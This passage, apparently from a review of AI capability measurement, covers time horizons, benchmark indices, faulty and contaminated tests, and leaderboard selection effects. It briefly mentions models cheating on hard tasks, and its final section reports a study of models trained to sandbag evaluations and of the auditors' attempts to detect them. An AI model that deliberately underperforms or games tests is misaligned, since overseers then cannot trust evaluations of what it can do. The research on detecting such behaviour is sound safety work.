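Under Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, an evaluator would discard these runs because they weren't attempts at the task. But if a model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining runs are mostly on easier tasks and make the model look stronger than it is. A better solution would be to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and the two larger ones are far above 16 hours, the most its suite can measure reliably.

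### Task selection

*How to game the METR plot* objects that a few tasks of one type can greatly affect the horizon. According to this critique, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result for tasks of two to four hours rested on only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Because METR had published descriptions of the tasks, a developer could train its model on similar contests and raise its horizon without making it better at other work.

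METR's second suite, with more long tasks, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine other benchmarks to see whether they follow the same trend, in areas including mathematics, scientific reasoning, computer use and self-driving. The growth rates were generally similar to the original seven-month doubling, but the horizons were very different. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also says many of the nine benchmarks have less robust data than its own suite.

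This answers the objection that exponential growth is specific to METR's software tasks, but it doesn't mean that a 12-hour horizon on those tasks also applies to law or medicine. Even within software, the time a task takes people can be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, and quickly finish some work that takes people very long.

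### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to show much about AI's effect on jobs. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents, and few punish mistakes or require efficient use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people.

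METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks. It says AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests. METR also says its human completion times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

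The November suite includes tasks that require judgement. In one, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but they support the view that progress is slower where a program can't check the answer. Reinforcement learning is also easiest to apply where answers can be checked automatically, as in mathematics and programming.

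Company records provide a more direct comparison with real work. Naam found in company data that AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He also found that the horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

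Familiarity with a project may explain much of this gap. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR timed. That would still leave a factor of three or four, which could come from the messiness of the work or from errors in predicting horizons from an index. Either way, a manager who used METR's horizon to decide what to delegate would expect far too much of the AI.

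### The 50% bar

Marcus also objects to defining ability by a 50% success rate, which would be useless for many jobs. METR replies that a 99% horizon would be very hard to measure. On the curve for Opus 4.5, that horizon would be about seven seconds. METR would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could determine the result. Because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

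OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt that this holds for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports its agents' success rates on internal research tasks. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks estimated to take four to eight. A logistic curve through each month's two rates, placed at the middle of their time ranges, gives a rough time horizon for that month.

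| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a pace similar to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents improved a lot on long tasks they used to fail, but apparently did not become much more reliable on short ones. This would fit Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

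The calculation is only a rough check, because it extends a curve from two ranges to shorter tasks. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as their confidence grew, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, it shows how two people could disagree about whether progress was fast when looking at the same agents. A company that checks every result can benefit from a rising 50% horizon, but one that wants to leave the agents unsupervised needs the 80% horizon, or a stricter one, to rise.

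### The UK's cybersecurity series

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes its own measurements of the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. At the first rate, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and at the second by a factor of 5.9. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that two newer models then exceeded both trends.

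Both estimates fit the models available at the time but understated the growth that followed. The two latest results could mean that growth has sped up again, or they could be a single jump, after which the earlier pace resumes. A line fitted to past models can't distinguish these possibilities, which lead to very different forecasts even one year ahead.

Because the institute's series uses its own tasks, the faster growth since 2024 is unlikely to be peculiar to METR's suite. The series is weaker evidence about work that requires judgement, since a program can usually check whether an attempt to break into a computer system succeeded.

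## The Epoch Capabilities Index and forecasts from general scores

METR had to write and time hundreds of tasks to build its trend, and by 2026 the strongest models could do most of them. Using existing benchmark scores takes less work, but few benchmarks stay useful for long. The best current models get nearly everything right on a common-sense test from 2019, while the models of 2019 would score zero on a current test of research mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joined 38 benchmarks into one long scale. Epoch AI, the research institute behind most of this work, publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded the original study, but the index is independent, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

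### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method applies the logistic formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each model has one capability, which replaces ability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model should score 50%, and a slope, which replaces discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale for both ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

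| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but is useful over a narrower range. A model needs about 13 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML.

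Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, filling about a fifth of the score matrix. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Their single scale gives each model only one number, whereas BenchPress, which fills in missing scores, uses two further numbers to describe each model's particular strengths. The fit doesn't use release dates or training computation, so any rise in capability over time on this scale comes from the scores, not from an assumption about progress.

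### Two models and one shared benchmark

In this invented example, model A is older than model B, and each has taken two of three tests. All three tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Old test | Shared test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 27% | not taken |
| B | not taken | 73% | 12% |

On the logit scale, these scores are 2 and −1 for A, and 1 and −2 for B. The scale has no natural zero, so we can set the old test's difficulty to 0. (Ho and colleagues did this with WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.) A's 88% on the old test then gives A a capability of 2. A's 27% on the shared test puts that test's difficulty one unit above A's capability, at 3. B's 73% on the same test puts B's capability one unit above that difficulty, at 4. B's 12% on the new test puts that test's difficulty two units above B's capability, at 6.

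We can now say that the new test is six units harder than the old one, although no model has taken both. The formula also predicts that B would get 98% on the old test and A would get 2% on the new one.

The shared test is the only link, so any mistake about it affects every estimate beyond it. If its slope were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put B at 3, only one unit above A. Those two scores can't show which slope is right. If B's developer had trained B on the shared test's questions, the calculation would overestimate B's capability and therefore the new test's difficulty.

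A benchmark's slope affects how large a gap in ECI its scores suggest. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI lists 8% for GPT-5 nano and 19% for GPT-5 mini, two small OpenAI models. Their ECIs, which also draw on other benchmarks, are about 139 and 142. If FrontierMath had a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, those two scores alone would suggest a gap of 12 ECI points instead of about 3.

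More overlap between benchmarks makes such mistakes less likely. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The current index requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score outside that range is weak evidence of how far the model is above or below the benchmark.

### The meaning of a point

Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so only the gaps between models are meaningful. GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. On any one benchmark, a gap of a given size always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. A ten-point gap multiplies them by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML.

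Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, a critique of such scales, objects that modelling assumptions determine the spacing, as they do for IQ scores. Ho and colleagues' own checks support this objection. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. On the straight line, going from 50% to 70% takes as much extra capability as going from 70% to 90%. On the S-shaped curve, the second step takes about 60% more capability than the first. Both versions predicted held-out scores about equally well, so the data don't show which spacing is right.

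A gap in points is easier to interpret as a change in task length. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted this relationship on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. But the conversion from points to task length is only as reliable as METR's horizon is for the kind of work being assessed. In Naam's company data, described in the last section, AI agents managed far shorter research tasks than the index would suggest.

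### Why old scores change

Because Epoch AI fits all the numbers together, a new result for one model can change the scores of others. Suppose a third model takes the old test and the shared test in the example, and its results suggest that the shared test's difficulty is 2, not 3. If the new fit puts that difficulty at 2.5, B's estimated capability falls from 4 to 3.5, although B has taken no new test.

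New benchmarks are especially likely to cause such changes. At first, most models score near zero, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think this causes their method to overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks. Better estimates become possible only when stronger models start to do well.

Epoch AI sets the gap between its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 20 points. If new results brought GPT-5 closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that gap would stay at 20 points and the gaps between other models would look larger.

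Most changes in scores so far seem to be small. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025 and 142.7 in a later one. The uncertainty about older models is much larger. The earlier table gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and the upper end of that interval is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed to a Bayesian version of the method, announced in *Our latest work*. This version estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. Each model now has a 90% interval, except the two anchors, whose scores are fixed by definition. The intervals therefore describe a model's position relative to the anchors.

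### Faster growth since 2024

Over the whole period that Ho and colleagues studied, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the original scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To test whether the pace had changed, the researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, estimating the date of the bend and both slopes from the data. They counted a change as an acceleration if the second slope was at least twice the first.

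In initial tests on simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress across all models within two to three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions.

In the real data, capability growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. This is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the researchers' own threshold. Epoch AI reports the change in ECI points as an increase from about 8 a year to about 15. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

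With so many false alarms, a single bend is weak evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, comparing eight curves on four measures of progress. The curves included a single straight line, a line with a possible bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that speed up continuously, one of which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added a data point and repeated. Because the test measured prediction errors, a flexible curve could not score well just by fitting past data.

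The separate lines predicted best on three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks). Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The jump may explain why the earlier method put the bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump, so the fit may have moved the bend earlier to compensate. Epoch AI also acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single bend.

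The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers have not concentrated on in training. However, this measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate cover mostly programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning. They also overlap, because the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks. The results are therefore good evidence of faster progress in these two fields, but much weaker evidence of faster progress in work whose quality is hard to check.

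*General capability* raises a related objection, that the benchmarks depend on the models. People design new tests around what current models almost manage, and developers train models for the tests in use. Ho and colleagues looked for one form of this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that they ignore, using only tests created since 2024. Models appeared 0.12 units stronger on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress, but the difference could be due to chance.

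Later results have stayed close to the faster trend. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5, released ten months earlier, scored 150. From there, growth of 8 points a year would have brought the best score to 157, and growth of 15 points a year to between 162 and 163. Epoch AI has more recently estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

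This agreement doesn't show which curve to use for longer forecasts. Several of the continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines in Epoch AI's test, and they predict much higher scores a few years ahead. A straight line can also fail when methods change. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, would have underestimated progress over the following year.

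### Abilities that one number hides

A single measure of capability predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The largest errors often involve models from the same developer. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better.

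To show such differences, Epoch AI also publishes scores for separate fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scores keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit but re-estimate a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. For example, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 would do as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics, although the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

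These scores compare models only with other models. If all models were poor at some kind of work, the fit would assign tests of that work a high difficulty, and no model's score would stand out as low. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECIs. A user could have learned from the index which models to try first, but not whether any was good enough.

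The general score also depends on which benchmarks exist. Dividing one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, although the questions would be the same. When Ho and colleagues randomly removed benchmarks and repeated the fit 100 times, annual growth was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units, so no small group of tests produced the trend. But removing benchmarks can't show how the results would change if someone added tests of work that none of the 38 covers. The collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and a model that excels in a narrow field may get a low ECI.

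### From a general score to a particular test

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) made general scores a forecasting tool. It used the published results of about 100 existing models, whereas an ordinary scaling law requires a developer to train a series of models of different sizes.

Different families of models get different scores from the same amount of training computation, so one curve from computation to score doesn't fit them all. Ruan and colleagues split the prediction into two steps. They summarised each model's benchmark results in a few general measures of capability, and assumed that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. The same S-shaped curve then relates capability to the score on a particular test for every family. A small, efficiently trained model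 and a large, inefficiently trained one with the same general capability should therefore get about the same score.

Using this method, Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth curves, which could be predicted from smaller models' results. They also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents, which take many actions to complete a task, from the models' results on simpler tests. This is particularly useful because agent tests are expensive to run and have few past results to draw a trend from.

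The drawback is that a forecast now depends on two relationships, either of which can change. Even if the second holds exactly, it can magnify an error in the first. Suppose the forecast ECI is 150 and the true value could be five points higher or lower, which is only about four months of progress either way at the recent rate. On WeirdML, the predicted score would be 59%, with a range of 49% to 68%. On ARC-AGI, where scores rise more steeply with ECI, the prediction would be 72%, with a range of 48% to 88%. If ability on a particular test diverges from general ability, even a perfect forecast of the general score would give the wrong result. For such benchmarks, Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may be better.

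### Agent scores forecast for early 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made forecasts of this kind that we can now check. They compared six methods. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training computation. Others first predicted a general score, either a statistical summary of results on many benchmarks or an Elo rating, and then used it to predict the benchmark score. Elo ratings come from chess, and for language models they are based on people's choices between two models' answers.

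The researchers tested the methods on past results from 38 models on a public leaderboard. They then chose to predict Elo ratings from release dates, and benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They forecast that at the beginning of 2026, a general-purpose agent with little elicitation would solve 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the best agents would solve 87%.

The forecast for the best agents was somewhat too high. The software company CodingFleet lists Claude's records on this benchmark, all reported by the developer. The latest at the start of 2026 was 80.9%, set by Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. That was about six points below the forecast, though a later Claude model reached 87.6%. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast would be too low, because their method didn't account for models that use more computation on each answer.

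An error of six points is small for a forecast made almost a year ahead, when Claude's record was still far lower. But it is one result on one benchmark, and the method could have been right partly by luck. Developers' published scores can't test the 54% forecast, because they usually come from agents with carefully chosen prompts and tools. The 33-point gap between the two forecasts shows how much elicitation matters, so a forecast that doesn't specify it could look accurate or badly wrong depending on whose result it is compared with.

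### Scores attainable for a given amount of computation

Release dates can help predict the best score any model will reach, but a developer planning a new model needs to know what a given computing budget can achieve. Ho and colleagues used their scale to estimate this from three series of Meta's Llama models, with the training method fixed within each series. Ten times as much computation raised capability by about 0.39 units, as much as the best models gained in eight months from all causes combined.

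Better training methods raise the whole line. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth every year. Their estimates range from no change to a fall to a fiftieth, mainly because the three series give different estimates of how much computation helps. A curve that predicts scores from computation can therefore become outdated even if it fitted perfectly at first.

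*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examines how quickly this happens on different tasks. It estimates the score that a developer can expect to reach with a given pretraining budget and current post-training methods. It uses a high quantile of existing models' scores at each level of computation as the attainable limit. The average would be too low because many of these models had poor post-training, and the highest score could be inflated by luck or leaked questions. The limit follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of computation increases.

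Comparing the curves for older and newer models shows whether the limit moves. On most tasks the curves stayed about the same, so a curve fitted to earlier models remained a reasonable guide to what later ones could achieve with the same pretraining budget. In mathematical reasoning, however, newer models scored above the old curve's limit for their budget.

This seems hard to reconcile with a sixfold annual improvement in training methods, which should raise scores on most tasks. The discrepancy may arise partly because the sixfold figure is very uncertain, and partly because the improvement differs between kinds of task. In the ADeLe study, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while reasoning models were stronger in logic and mathematics. If recent methods have mainly improved reasoning, the limit would move most in mathematics and least in tests of knowledge. A developer could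 then use an old curve to budget for a model that answers factual questions, but would need results from recent models to estimate what the same budget can achieve in mathematics.

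## Past scores that misstate what a model can do

A predictor learns from recorded scores, so errors in the records pass into its predictions. Random errors, such as lucky guesses, tend to average out over many results. Other errors consistently push scores up or down. Scores can be too low because a test rejects correct answers or an evaluator fails to bring out everything a model can do. They can be too high because a model memorized the questions during training or a developer published only its best result.

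### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified began as a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before programmers fixed the bug, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if its fix passes all of them.

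OpenAI put SWE-bench Verified together in 2024 from 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts reviewing each one, but many faults remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

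In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't cover. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests also check fixes for two others. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous faults.

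The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. If the other 362 problems are sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. An audit of failures also can't find tests that accept wrong solutions. The METR study of software maintainers described earlier suggests that such tests probably exist too.

Tests that reject correct work make scores too low, and the error grows with the model's ability. A model that can fix 30% of the bugs loses at most about five points, because it would have failed most of the faulty problems anyway, while one that can fix every bug loses up to 16. Scores therefore level off a little below 84% even if ability keeps rising. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which a forecaster could easily have mistaken for a slowdown in AI progress.

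Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% for the start of 2026 was about six points too high. Given the faults, we could not expect an agent to reach 87% through skill alone, so the miss is weak evidence of whether they had overestimated the agents' ability.

### Problems that models had already seen

Contamination means that a model was trained on test questions or answers. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct detail that this parameter was added to the software around version 4.1.

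OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem in the benchmark, using up to 15 turns of conversation. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Gemini could recite a problem's description and fix when given only the problem's identification number.

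Filtering the training data doesn't reliably keep test material out of it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews studies in which paraphrased questions got past filters that look for exact matches, and in which test material reached models through other datasets derived from the benchmark. A developer can also fit a model to a hidden test without seeing it, by submitting many versions and keeping the changes that raise the score.

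Contamination makes scores too high. OpenAI showed that the models had seen some of the problems, but it did not measure how many points this added. A later Claude model's reported score of 87.6% roughly shows how much the faulty problems now affect scores. If its developer ran all 500 problems, the model passed about 438. At most 418 of these can be sound, so it must have passed at least 20 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what some of the tests required, but the more worrying explanation is that it remembered the solutions.

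Faulty tests and contamination don't cancel out, because a faulty test affects every model that could otherwise have solved the problem, while contamination helps only the models trained on it. In the invented example below, a benchmark has 84 sound problems and 16 faulty ones, and only model Y was trained on the faulty ones.

| Model | Sound problems solved | Faulty problems passed | Score | Score with fair tests |
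|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 0 | 76 | 90 |
| Y | 70 | 10 | 80 | 83 |

(The last column assumes that, if the tests were fair, each model would solve the same share of the faulty problems as of the sound ones.) The two errors nearly cancel for Y but not for X, so the weaker model ranks first. OpenAI found evidence of this interaction in the real benchmark, where models that have seen a problem are more likely to know the unstated details its tests require. A predictor fitted to such scores would partly learn which models had seen the problems. It might also overestimate how good newer models are at programming, if they had more chances to see the problems.

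OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its check found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI competes with the developers whose models held the record, but Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, also now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of the 500 problems that it could validate on its own computers. It also significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a jump in its scores around that date could come from the new software.

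### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to leak, because visitors type whatever they like. They read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings that Pimpale and colleagues used in their forecasts. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time against it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before choosing one to release, and that the other versions' scores were not published. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 versions and Meta tested 27, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

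Publishing only the highest score creates a bias even if the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck and the highest probably includes the most. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy got 1069 points and the other got 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059.

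LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the intervals around 1069 and 1052 overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer still benefits from the noise when it publishes the higher score.

The size of the benefit is less certain. In simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. These figures differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how widely the versions' scores vary. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.2 above. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard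 deviation of about 65 points, while LMArena's 11 points from 50 tests requires only about 5.

A spread of 5 points is close to what luck in 3,000 votes would produce between identical models. Real versions differ more, so part of the winner's lead is genuine, at least as a measure of what voters like. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that the lucky part of the lead disappears as new votes arrive. It does disappear from the live leaderboard, but it remains in any score matrix that uses the launch-day rating.

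The published rating may also belong to a different model. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters, according to an LMArena statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly downloadable version to the site. In a score matrix, such a rating would be in the same row as another model's benchmark results.

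LMArena says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can use it. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison objected that LMArena's first replies did not address the main problem, that developers can publish their best score and withhold the others. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the published score, but developers can still withhold the other scores.

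Developers can also train models on data from the site. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, keeping the amount of training fixed. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show that Arena ratings would rise as much. Singh and colleagues had already cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard scores and Arena ratings, but that correlation comes from ordinary models and might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data.

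### Predictions that change what they predict

As in the ArenaHard experiment, a score's relation to other abilities can change once developers use the score to guide their work. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Its opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

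In ordinary statistics, the data come from a fixed source, and the best predictor is the one with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the predictor. If θ stands for the predictor's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on it, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = average error of predictor θ on data from D(θ)

When data change, people usually refit the predictor and use the new version. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening when nobody makes a forecast, but each percentage point of a forecast above 50% adds 0.2 points to that chance. A forecast of 70% then raises the true chance to 74%. Refitting gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and repeated refitting settles at 75%. At that point the forecast matches the chance it helped produce, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability.

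A stable predictor does not necessarily have the lowest risk. In their version of this example, which uses squared error, a forecast of 83% does slightly better than the stable one. It is too high, since the true chance becomes only 77%, but it makes the outcome less uncertain. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, or finding patterns in the data, from steering, or changing the data to make them easier to predict, which is how the 83% forecast gains its advantage.

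Developers could have the opposite effect, making a prediction less accurate by acting on it. Suppose the developer of model E, in the invented matrix from the first section, used the cheap mathematics test as a guide to programming ability and chose the training data that raised the mathematics score most. That score would rise quickly, but programming ability might not, which would explain why the fitted line overestimated E's programming score.

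Refitting the line with E included lowers its prediction for E from 75 to 62. But it also lowers the prediction for model D, which scored 51, from 50 to 44. The new line is worse for models whose developers didn't target the mathematics test, and the next developer to target the test could weaken the relation further.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges if the error function is well behaved and the data don't change too much when the predictor changes. Without these conditions, it may never converge. Refitting can also converge to a bad predictor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which it leads to the predictor with the highest performative risk. That predictor would still appear to be the best one on any further data collected while it was in use.

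These results are theorems, not measurements of AI benchmarks. Perdomo and colleagues tested their methods on a real dataset but simulated how people would respond to the predictor. They also assume that the same predictor always produces the same response, which is doubtful for AI developers, whose training methods change every few months. The ArenaHard experiment shows that training for one test can raise the score on that test with little benefit elsewhere. It is unknown how much this has weakened the relations used by tools such as BenchPress, and Ho and colleagues' comparison of reported and ignored benchmarks was inconclusive.

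### Abilities that a test doesn't bring out

A score can also be too low because the evaluator chose a poor prompt or gave the model the wrong tools, or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied both causes in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They are from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

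One team prepared five language models and trained two of them to score below their ability on certain tests. The team knew a trigger that restored the two models' normal performance, so it could measure how far below their ability they had scored. A second team, which didn't know the trigger, had to identify the two models. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five correctly. It wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the two trained to underperform.

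Much of the confusion came from prompts. The second team tried a range of prompts on each model, expecting large gains only from models that were holding back. But honest models improved too, sometimes after the team added irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Different models responded to different prompts, so one honest model's gain predicted another's poorly.

The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. For each test, it trained a model repeatedly on a single correct answer written by a stronger model. This restored full performance in every underperforming model the team tried it on, during the exercise or afterwards. A single science answer can't teach a model what it needs to know for hundreds of other questions, so the model must already have had most of that knowledge.

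Models that weren't holding back also gained. One improved by 10 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and a small unmodified Llama model improved by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. An ordinary test had therefore understated what even these models could do. The gains may be slightly too large, because the team kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score. They also made it hard to identify the models that were holding back, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

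The size of the gain from a demonstration can also mislead. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, one demonstration raised a model's score by about 35 points, while the trigger raised it by only 13. The other 22 or so points came from abilities that the usual test conditions didn't bring out, or that the model learned from the demonstration. In noughts and crosses, the gain clearly came from learning, because the computer opponent always played the same way. A model could win every game by copying the moves it had seen, and most models approached a perfect score.

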